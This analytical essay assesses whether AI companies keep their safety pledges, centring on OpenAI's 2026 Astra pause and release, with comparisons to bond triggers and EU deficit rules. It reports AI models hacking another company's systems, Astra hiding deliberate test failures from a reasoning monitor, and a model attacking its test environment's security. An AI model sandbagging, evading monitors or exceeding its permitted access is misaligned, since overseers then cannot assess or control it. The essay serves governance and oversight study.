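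In October, three METR researchers assessed the misalignment section, where Anthropic's argument had eight main claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Anthropic also claimed that its models were unlikely to have dangerous hidden aims, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did have them.

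In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

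Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from the internal version of the report, without the broad access that Anthropic announced for METR staff that month. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and its conclusions stayed the same. If Anthropic had mainly wanted praise, it would probably have vetoed or redacted the review.

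Reviews like this can also change what a company publishes. METR had earlier issued two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the second version anticipated. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) brought METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace to the general public and contrasted it with Amodei's calls to slow down.

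The new system has therefore produced more information than the old one, some of it embarrassing to Anthropic. But it is slower than a pledge to pause, which would have applied before Anthropic trained or released a dangerous model. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date, on 20 October. If Anthropic waited the full six months between reports and the next review took equally long, a model released on 16 July could be in use for about nine months before outsiders published an assessment of it. Anthropic can issue updates on individual models sooner, but the policy does not normally require it to wait for an outside review.

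METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken over time, because it depends on the models' limited capabilities and Anthropic is working to make them more capable. Once they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for going ahead will have to rest on the safeguards and training that METR found inadequate as evidence. The 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to stop at that point if its safeguards were not ready, whereas version 3.0 generally requires it to describe the risk and explain why it is continuing.

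## OpenAI's pledge to halt development, 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, OpenAI still had a policy of halting development if a model reached a "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI paused some of its training over the summer. On 1 September, it rated a model Critical for the first time, and it released the model two days later. This case tests a pledge to stop more directly than Anthropic's does, because OpenAI reached the trigger while its pledge was still in force. But a serious security incident in July makes it hard to tell what caused the pause.

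### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of risk, from low to critical. OpenAI planned to score each model with and without its safeguards. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. A model with critical abilities could therefore stay in development if safeguards reduced its risk to high or lower. The limit on development applied as soon as OpenAI forecast that a model would become critical, but it exempted work that made models safer.

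The document included a hypothetical case that resembles what happened in 2026. In it, staff predict that a model will reach critical hacking ability within six months. The chief executive agrees, and the company stops training the model until safeguards are in place. An outside auditor then checks the safeguards before the model reaches that level, if OpenAI can find a qualified one.

In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical, and changed the rules:

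| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Risk with safeguards must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Developing a Critical model | Risk with safeguards must be high or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Critical hacking ability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in all software projects, without human help | Doing so in many well-defended critical systems |
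| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks it is warranted |

In both versions, a model could also reach Critical by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

The new definition of hacking ability made the trigger easier to reach, since no model is likely to break into all software, as the old definition required. But the halt itself became weaker. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI needed working safeguards before it could continue development. Under the 2025 wording, the halt ends once the company has specified what the safeguards should be, which it could do quickly. Another rule in the same document partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is in development.

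But OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, on the advice of the company's own Safety Advisory Group. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a promise to sufficiently minimise risk could be made at any level of danger, so it doesn't specify how much protection each level needs.

The 2023 policy gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, but it is also unclear how much of that team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

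Outsiders could easily have expected a firmer rule. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an online review of the 2025 version, described the critical level as one at which a company should stop training a model and ideally return to an earlier version or, if necessary, delete the model.

### From the July incident to the August announcement

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the hack of its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

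Four days later, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several outside experts who thought the models had already reached the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the policy supported this, but he noted that the policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which might mean a model has to take control of the core of an operating system to meet the threshold. OpenAI did not say whether the models had met it, and promised a technical report.

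Johnson also returned to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had exempted from certain safeguards because it believed the model lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident had reportedly worked independently for days, so by OpenAI's interpretation they seemed to need those safeguards. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. The company could still argue that the requirement did not apply to tests, because it concerned "large-scale internal deployment".

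The formal decision concerned Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, based on tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

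Like Anthropic with its biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI acted on a reasonable suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But it did not announce a general halt to Astra's development.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown and said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered its original framework obsolete for models that could hack on their own.

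### What stopped, and for how long

Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's posts describe several overlapping restrictions:

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Gradually, with tighter controls |
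| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | By 4 August | After two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | As each project met them; many were still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Date not announced | Still on hold on 1 September |

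OpenAI did not say when the two-week pause began. But on 18 August it described the pause as finished, so it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. That conclusion therefore can't have caused the pause.

The length of the hold on the largest run is less certain. It lasted 39 days if it began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the breach, or 21 days if it began with the Astra announcement on 7 August. It is also unclear how far the run had got before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it.

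The hold overlapped with OpenAI's rewrite of its framework but did not depend on it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run resumed once new safety and security requirements for its training environment were in place. OpenAI had not yet published a new framework.

OpenAI slowed its most advanced research for several weeks but did not halt development in the ordinary sense. Much of its work continued, including smaller training runs and tests, and some work on Astra that already met the stricter requirements. It prioritized moving safety research into the more secure environments. The restrictions it announced did not include a pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

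OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved staff from other work to security and safety. It gave no dollar figure, and it hadn't announced a release date for Astra beforehand, so outsiders can't calculate how long the slowdown delayed the model's release.

OpenAI did publish one continuing cost, the 20% overhead of its new monitoring. The percentage applies only to the computing power that the monitored models use while running. eWeek described this as dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to monitoring, which would be true only if the company monitored everything the cluster did. If monitored work accounted for 30% of OpenAI's computing needs, the monitoring would add

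0.20 × 30% = 6%

to the total. This could still be a great deal of money for a company of OpenAI's size.

### Whether the pledge required the pause

Fortune noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI presented its new controls on Astra as an application of the framework. But when it described the two-week pause in September, it said the purpose was to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face incident. In its posts about the slowdown, OpenAI never said that its promise to halt further development required it.

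Read literally, the pledge may never have required a pause. OpenAI did not formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, after it had introduced stronger safeguards, restarted the largest run and decided that Astra was safe enough to release. If it had also specified its Critical standard by that date, the pledge did not require a halt at any point.

On a stricter reading, the duty began when OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability, because the 2025 policy also required extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecast would reach that level. OpenAI's actions fit the safeguards requirement fairly well, since it stopped Astra work that lacked the new protections. But a rule that lets protected work continue is much easier to keep than one that stops all development. The policy contained both rules, and the public could not tell in advance which one OpenAI would follow.

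### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, classified Astra as Critical for hacking, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for AI self-improvement. In one internal test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and turned them into a working attack within 29 hours, while experts supervised but gave no technical help. The browser lacked some of its usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

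An outside evaluator, Irregular, found less clear evidence. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest realistic challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A company determined to avoid the classification could have used that result to argue that Astra fell short of Critical. OpenAI deserves some credit for not doing so, although it gave up fairly little by accepting the classification once it had decided that Astra could go on sale anyway.

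OpenAI based its case for the release on several safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, used separate programs to detect misuse, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that ordinary users could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code, but not for creating attacks. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the advanced functions first and planned to extend it to other trusted users.

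The extra layers matter because training alone did not stop every harmful request. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's training, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

An attacker would also have to get past the other safeguards, so this is not the chance of obtaining dangerous help. But it shows why an evaluator needs to know how well the whole system works. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on this.

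OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities. This also makes the classification less certain, because a model that deliberately failed tests could appear to be below a threshold it had crossed.

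These experiments show what Astra could do when instructed, not what it tends to do. In tests where models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent.

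No outside tester could approve or block the release. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. In the hypothetical case from 2023, an independent audit of the safeguards would have come before the company developed the model into the Critical range. In 2026, OpenAI described outside tests of Astra's abilities and monitorability, but no independent audit of the safeguards.

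### The missing standard

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. The September system card still used the 2025 thresholds, and OpenAI is not known to have published a rewritten framework by early December. By November, it had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the detailed public case for releasing a Critical model concerns the September version.

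Outsiders therefore have a description of the safeguards OpenAI chose for Astra, but no general standard for what the next Critical model must have. If a future model had weaker monitoring, OpenAI could again call its safeguards sufficient, and nobody outside the company could point to a minimum it had failed to meet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes in more detail how the company protects models during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access and automatically stops a run if monitors detect that a model has got online. In research runs, a system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

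An independent assessor could test the 35-second figure, which makes it much more useful than a promise to sufficiently minimise risk. But the 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the instruction. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those limits still apply to alerts that need human review, a model could keep working for about an hour before the 35 seconds start.

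### Two explanations for the pause

One explanation is that the pledge worked. OpenAI had defined a dangerous level of hacking ability years earlier, tested for it, and restricted a valuable model, Astra, when it could no longer rule that level out. The decision also had consequences beyond the response to the breach. OpenAI already required monitoring when its leading models used tools in training and tests, and after 7 August it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release.

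The other explanation is that OpenAI slowed down because its models had hacked another company. The timing of the two-week pause strongly supports this. Outside pressure was also growing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Fortune, OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it also said the incident had underscored their urgency.

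The incident probably caused the two-week pause, and the framework probably explains much of the additional caution over Astra. Either could have caused the hold on the largest run. The hold concerned future versions of Astra, which fits the first explanation, but OpenAI has not said when it began or whether the Astra decision extended it.

There is less evidence so far that OpenAI rewrote its rule to escape it. After announcing the rewrite, OpenAI classified and released Astra under the old thresholds. It didn't need a weaker rule, because the existing one already let its leaders decide when the safeguards were good enough. Announcing the rewrite 11 days after the threshold became relevant still looks bad, for the same reason that Anthropic's late changes did.

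Internal records could settle much of this, especially the dated orders to stop each kind of work and the reasons managers gave at the time. The pledge had a real effect if managers cited the Critical threshold when they ordered the largest run held, and it probably mattered less if they cited only the breach. The date on which OpenAI specified its Critical standard would show whether it worked on Astra without one. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations would show whether anyone proposed a longer halt and whether the company's leaders overruled them.

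Without those records, the summer's pause is weak evidence about the pledge, because a company with no pledge might well have paused too. Suppose that a company that took its pledge seriously had a 90% chance of pausing in these circumstances, and a company that responded only to scandals had a 75% chance. Seeing the pause should move an observer who thought the two equally likely from 50% to

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 55%

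in favour of the serious company. A Critical classification without a public scandal would be a better test. If the second company then had only a 20% chance of holding back work that its safeguards didn't yet cover, seeing OpenAI do so would move the same observer from 50% to about 82%. OpenAI may face such a test in biology, where it says it has begun preparing for models that reach Critical.

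## The record at other companies and in other fields

OpenAI's summer pauses are one ambiguous case. To judge a new promise, an evaluator also needs the base rate at which organisations have kept comparable promises. Many AI companies have made identical promises to governments, which makes their records easy to compare. Finance and public policy provide examples of promises whose rare triggers have clearly occurred, which AI mostly lacks.

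### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

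The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

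A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a constructive step even if another of its actions went against the promise.

The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and audio. Many companies earned full marks because they made no image or audio models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. A commitment that binds only in extreme scenarios can likewise have a perfect record because its trigger has not yet occurred.

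Even a high score for work a company really did is weak evidence that it would keep an extreme promise. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but customers want that information anyway. Suppose that a company that would keep an expensive promise publishes a given safety report 95% of the time, and one that would break it publishes the report 85% of the time, because reports are cheap and missing ones are embarrassing. Seeing the report should move an observer from 50% to

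0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

in favour of the company that would keep the expensive promise. A missing report tells the observer more, because it lowers the figure to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15) = 25%. Everyday promises are therefore more useful for ruling companies out than for finding ones to trust. The two companies with the best White House scores are also the ones that removed a cap on investors' returns and withdrew a pledge to pause.

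### The promises made in Seoul

The promises companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were much closer to extreme-scenario commitments. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The deadline for publishing was the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

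Many companies did not publish a document, which was the easy part. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, about a month after the deadline, so at most twelve of the twenty signatories were on time. The count was still twelve in December. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

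Companies that published something could still fall short. The Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the promise.

METR's December comparison found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. Those eight companies are 40% of the 20 that had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. The other twelve signatories had not said in a published framework what would make them stop, so outsiders cannot tell when that part of the promise applies and could hardly identify a breach.

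### Google DeepMind's wording on a hold

Google DeepMind published its first framework in the same month as the Seoul summit. The company defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and planned tests to give warning before a model reached one. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model set off the warning before the protections were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols" to make sure no model reached a critical level unprotected. One example was a more precise early-warning test.

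The first "or" would let the company stop releasing a model but continue developing it. The second would let it continue both, as long as better tests made it confident that the model was still below the critical level. More testing is a sensible response to an early warning, but it burdens the company much less than a hold, and the company chose between the two.

Version 2.0, summarised in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), expanded the framework to address deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Version 3.0 made most critical levels part of the company's criteria for deciding which risks were acceptable. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its levels for misalignment as exploratory and attached no explicit criteria to them, so it set no definite threshold for the danger that a model might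 undermine human control.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, made some duties start earlier. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online analysis, it introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate protections before a model reaches a critical level. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic's rewrites that spring made its automated-research trigger apply later. An earlier duty to assess a model makes it more likely that protections will be ready in time, but it doesn't commit the company to stop if they aren't.

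### Credit Suisse's crisis bonds

Banks sell additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds to absorb losses in a rare disaster. Buyers usually collect high interest in ordinary years, but in a crisis the bank can convert the bonds into shares or, with some versions, write them off and owe the holders nothing. In March 2023, Credit Suisse had thirteen publicly issued series that could be written off, paying between 3% and 9.75% interest.

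On Sunday 19 March, the Swiss government announced that UBS, a larger bank, would take over the failing Credit Suisse. The same day, the regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. FINMA (2023) gave two grounds for the order. First, the bonds' terms required a complete write-off in a "viability event", in particular if the bank received extraordinary government support, and Credit Suisse had just received emergency loans with a federal guarantee. Second, the government had passed an emergency rule that day authorising FINMA to order the write-off.

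The trigger left much to judgement because, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, it depended on FINMA determining that the bank would have failed without the support. The bonds still absorbed the loss within a day. According to CDBF's legal commentary *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), the write-off and a 9 billion franc state guarantee together provided a cushion of about 25 billion francs, which made the takeover acceptable to UBS's board.

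WealthBriefing reports that bondholders were furious, partly because UBS paid 3 billion francs for Credit Suisse. Shareholders therefore recovered some money while bondholders lost everything, even though creditors normally rank ahead of shareholders when a company fails. About 3,000 investors appealed.

In October 2025, a Swiss court sided with the bondholders. The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that the viability event had not occurred, because the bank still met its capital requirements and the government had helped it with a shortage of cash, not capital. The court also found the emergency rule unconstitutional in several respects. Credit Suisse had written in an email that Sunday afternoon that the bonds' terms did not allow a write-off.

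CDBF criticises the ruling as too formal. It argues that the bank had enough capital on paper but not enough to win back depositors' confidence, and that temporary nationalisation, the realistic alternative, would also have required a write-off. It adds that investors had seen the danger, because the bonds traded at around 30% of their face value before that weekend. At that price they were worth about 5 billion francs, so any damages might be less than the full 16.5 billion.

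FINMA and UBS appealed. According to Lindemann Law, a Swiss firm, the Federal Supreme Court suspended the ruling during the appeal, so the bonds remain worthless. The case was still pending in late October 2026, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reported that the court had upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse staff bonuses. Feller and Frey's *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026) reports that the court has also backed the use of emergency powers in a separate claim against the state.

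Investors had paid their money years before the crisis. When the dispute began, they had to go to court, and after more than three years they had recovered nothing through the Swiss cases. Under a windfall clause, by contrast, the company would hold the money and the charity would have to sue for it.

The Credit Suisse bonds, however, may not be an example of a kept promise. If the lower court was right, the conditions for the loss had not been met, and the Swiss state imposed it anyway because it needed a rescue before the markets opened.

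### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried to remove this kind of judgement from its pandemic bonds. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, it designed a fund to send money quickly to the poorest countries in a large outbreak. In 2017 it sold bonds and arranged similar contracts, called swaps, with insurers for up to $425 million of cover. Investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met a fixed formula. In return they received high interest, 11.1 percentage points above a standard market rate on the riskier bonds, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank*.

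The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out the formula for a coronavirus. All of these conditions had to hold:

1. There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending.
2. At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
3. Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases.
4. More than one country had suffered at least 20 deaths.
5. Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

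An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculations. Covid-19 was obviously a pandemic well before it satisfied them:

| Date | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Outbreak begins | 0 |
| 24 March 2020 | The 12-week wait ends | 84 |
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition | 91 |
| 17 April | AIR Worldwide reports that Covid-19 has met every condition | 108 |
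| 27 April | The fund allocates the money to 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money has arrived | 274 |

The bonds and swaps paid the maximum for a coronavirus. There were two classes, and Artemis, a news service on this market, explains that a coronavirus could claim one-sixth of the $275 million in the safer class and all of the $150 million in the riskier one:

16.67% × $275 million + $150 million ≈ $195.84 million.

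Donor governments had paid $107.2 million in premiums for the cover, so the poorest countries received more than the donors had spent.

The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reported that aid specialists criticised the delay. Critics had already faulted the bonds for paying nothing during the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018, according to Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020). During that epidemic and a smaller outbreak earlier that year, the Democratic Republic of the Congo received $61.4 million from a separate part of the fund, which donors could release without the formula.

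The World Bank replied that the insurance had paid out early in the poorest countries' outbreaks. When Covid-19 met the conditions for payment, those countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world's total. This is a fair point, but countries that do little testing report few cases. The money would also have been most useful before the virus spread, and the rules barred countries from spending it on preparing for an outbreak. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

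The contract's 12-week wait accounted for 84 of the 118 days before the fund allocated the money, and nobody had the power to shorten it. A fixed formula makes it harder to avoid paying, but it also prevents earlier payment when the need is obvious. It also doesn't remove all uncertainty about whether payment is due. Earlier in April, Gulf Times reported, one bondholder's calculations pointed to a payout, while another thought cases were still not growing fast enough to trigger one.

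### The European Union's deficit fines

The European Union's deficit rules show what can happen when the parties to a promise judge one another. Member states have agreed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product. If a country exceeds the limit, the European Commission can propose an excessive deficit procedure. The Council, which represents the member governments, then tells the country how to reduce its deficit and by when. A fine can follow only if the country fails to take effective action.

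The Commission had opened 38 excessive deficit procedures by July 2016 (auf dem Brinke, 2016, *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*). Those that had ended lasted four years on average. At least eleven more have followed, including the ten on the Council of the EU's current list (*Excessive deficit procedure*) and one against Malta. Across these 49 or more procedures, no country has paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

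None of the 49 procedures led to a fine, but most countries brought their deficits down before a fine became due, so the lack of fines doesn't mean that the promise was broken 49 times. The average deficit was 5% of GDP when a procedure opened, and nearly all were back below 3% when it closed. The procedure may have contributed to this, but economic recoveries also shrink deficits, and auf dem Brinke says we can't know how much of the reduction was due to the procedure.

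Spain and Portugal provided a clearer test in 2016. On 12 July, the Council found that neither had taken effective action. Portugal's fine should in principle have been 0.2% of its GDP, or about €359 million. The Council could reduce or cancel it because of exceptional economic circumstances, or after a reasoned request from Portugal.

The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) states that no exceptional circumstances existed and rejects Portugal's argument that a fine would make the deficit harder to correct, because the sum was small enough to manage. It still cancels the whole fine, citing Portugal's earlier spending cuts and reforms and its commitments to do more in 2016 and 2017. In effect, the Council accepted new commitments instead of penalizing Portugal for breaking an earlier one. The Council also found no exceptional circumstances in Spain's case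 and cancelled its fine too.

The Commission had recommended the cancellations. Its economics commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, said that even symbolic sanctions "would not have been understood by the public" at a time of widespread doubt about Europe (The Local, 2016). The same article reported that Germany had long wanted sanctions, while France and Italy, which often overspent, opposed them.

A country can't vote on its own case, but many of the governments that vote may need leniency themselves. Twelve of the 27 member states missed the 3% standard in 2025, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *How does the EU ensure that its member states keep their budgets*. The Court of Audit's *Compliance and enforcement* notes that the EU's Court of Justice has no authority over budgetary policy, so no judge can force the Council to act.

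A 2024 reform replaced the single large fine with smaller repeated fines of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the country takes effective action. For Portugal in 2016, each payment would have been about €90 million, so four payments would have equalled the old fine. Smaller fines should be politically easier to impose.

Bulgaria may become the first euro-area country to be fined for failing to correct an excessive deficit, according to Ionescu's *Din cauza deficitului bugetar, Bulgaria riscă să bifeze o premieră negativă* (2026). The Council opened a procedure against it in July 2026 and gave it until 15 October to present measures. On 24 November, the Commission recommended sanctions, according to Mediapool's *ЕК предлага глоба за България заради несправяне със свръхдефицита* (2026). The member governments decide whether to impose them. Bulgaria is much smaller than France or Italy,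 so fining it would not show that the Council would fine them.

### What the three cases have in common, and where they differ

The cases differ on four features that could plausibly affect whether anyone keeps a promise:

| | Credit Suisse bonds | Pandemic bonds | EU deficit fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly discretionary | Automatic | Discretionary |
| Money set aside in advance | Yes | Yes | No |
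| Independent judge | Partly: a regulator that was also arranging the rescue, then the courts | Yes: an outside firm | No: other member governments |
| Party with a strong interest in enforcement, and the power to act | Yes: the Swiss state | No: the countries due to receive the money had no vote | No: governments disagreed |
| Result | Absorbed the loss in a day, perhaps unlawfully | Paid in full after about four months | No fines |

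The clearest pattern is that commitments were kept when the money was set aside in advance. Both sets of bonds worked as promised, and in both cases investors had already paid. The deficit fines depended on collecting new money from governments that did not want to pay, and nobody has collected any.

Whether the trigger was automatic is a much weaker predictor of whether a promise was kept. The partly discretionary trigger worked within a day because the government that controlled it urgently wanted the money. The deficit rules left discretion to governments that mostly did not want to enforce them. Discretion seems to weaken a promise when the people exercising it would prefer to let the promiser off, as an AI company's executives and board usually would.

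Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to pause most resemble the deficit rules, because each company judged for itself whether the conditions for a pause were met and had set no money aside. A pause is also harder to guarantee in advance than a payment, because a company can deposit money that it would lose by continuing but can't carry out the pause itself before the danger arises.

Three cases can't prove that setting money aside makes the difference. Suppose that none of the four features mattered, and that each was equally likely to be present or absent in each case. Any one feature would still match all three results with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. The chance that at least one of the four would match them is

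1 − (7/8)⁴ ≈ 41%.

The cases are also not a random sample, because they are famous partly for how they turned out. Their outcomes may have depended on whether the party that would pay had a say in the decision, rather than on whether it had paid in advance. Bond investors had put up their money in advance, accepting a possible loss in exchange for high interest, but they also had no say in whether they lost it. The governments facing deficit fines were members of the body that would impose them.

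Researchers have studied fiscal rules in far more countries and years. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares EU countries' figures with four main fiscal rules, including the deficit limit of 3% of GDP, without adjusting for the exceptions the law allows. Between 1998 and 2021, countries complied in just over half of all cases. Sweden and Denmark complied at least two-thirds of the time, and France and Italy at most one-third.

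Countries that set up independent budget watchdogs before 2011 scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than those that set them up later. The watchdogs may have helped, but a government that already wants sound budgets may be more willing to create one, and might have kept the rules anyway. López-Villavicencio (2024) used statistical methods designed to separate cause from correlation and concluded that countries do not need strong fiscal rules to achieve better fiscal discipline.

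After 2011, the EU treated a country as broadly compliant with two of the rules if it missed them by no more than 0.5% of GDP, a tolerance meant to allow for small errors. In the same data, the average shortfall among countries that missed those rules then converged on 0.5%, as governments came to treat the tolerance as part of the limit.

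## Reaching a judgement on a new pledge

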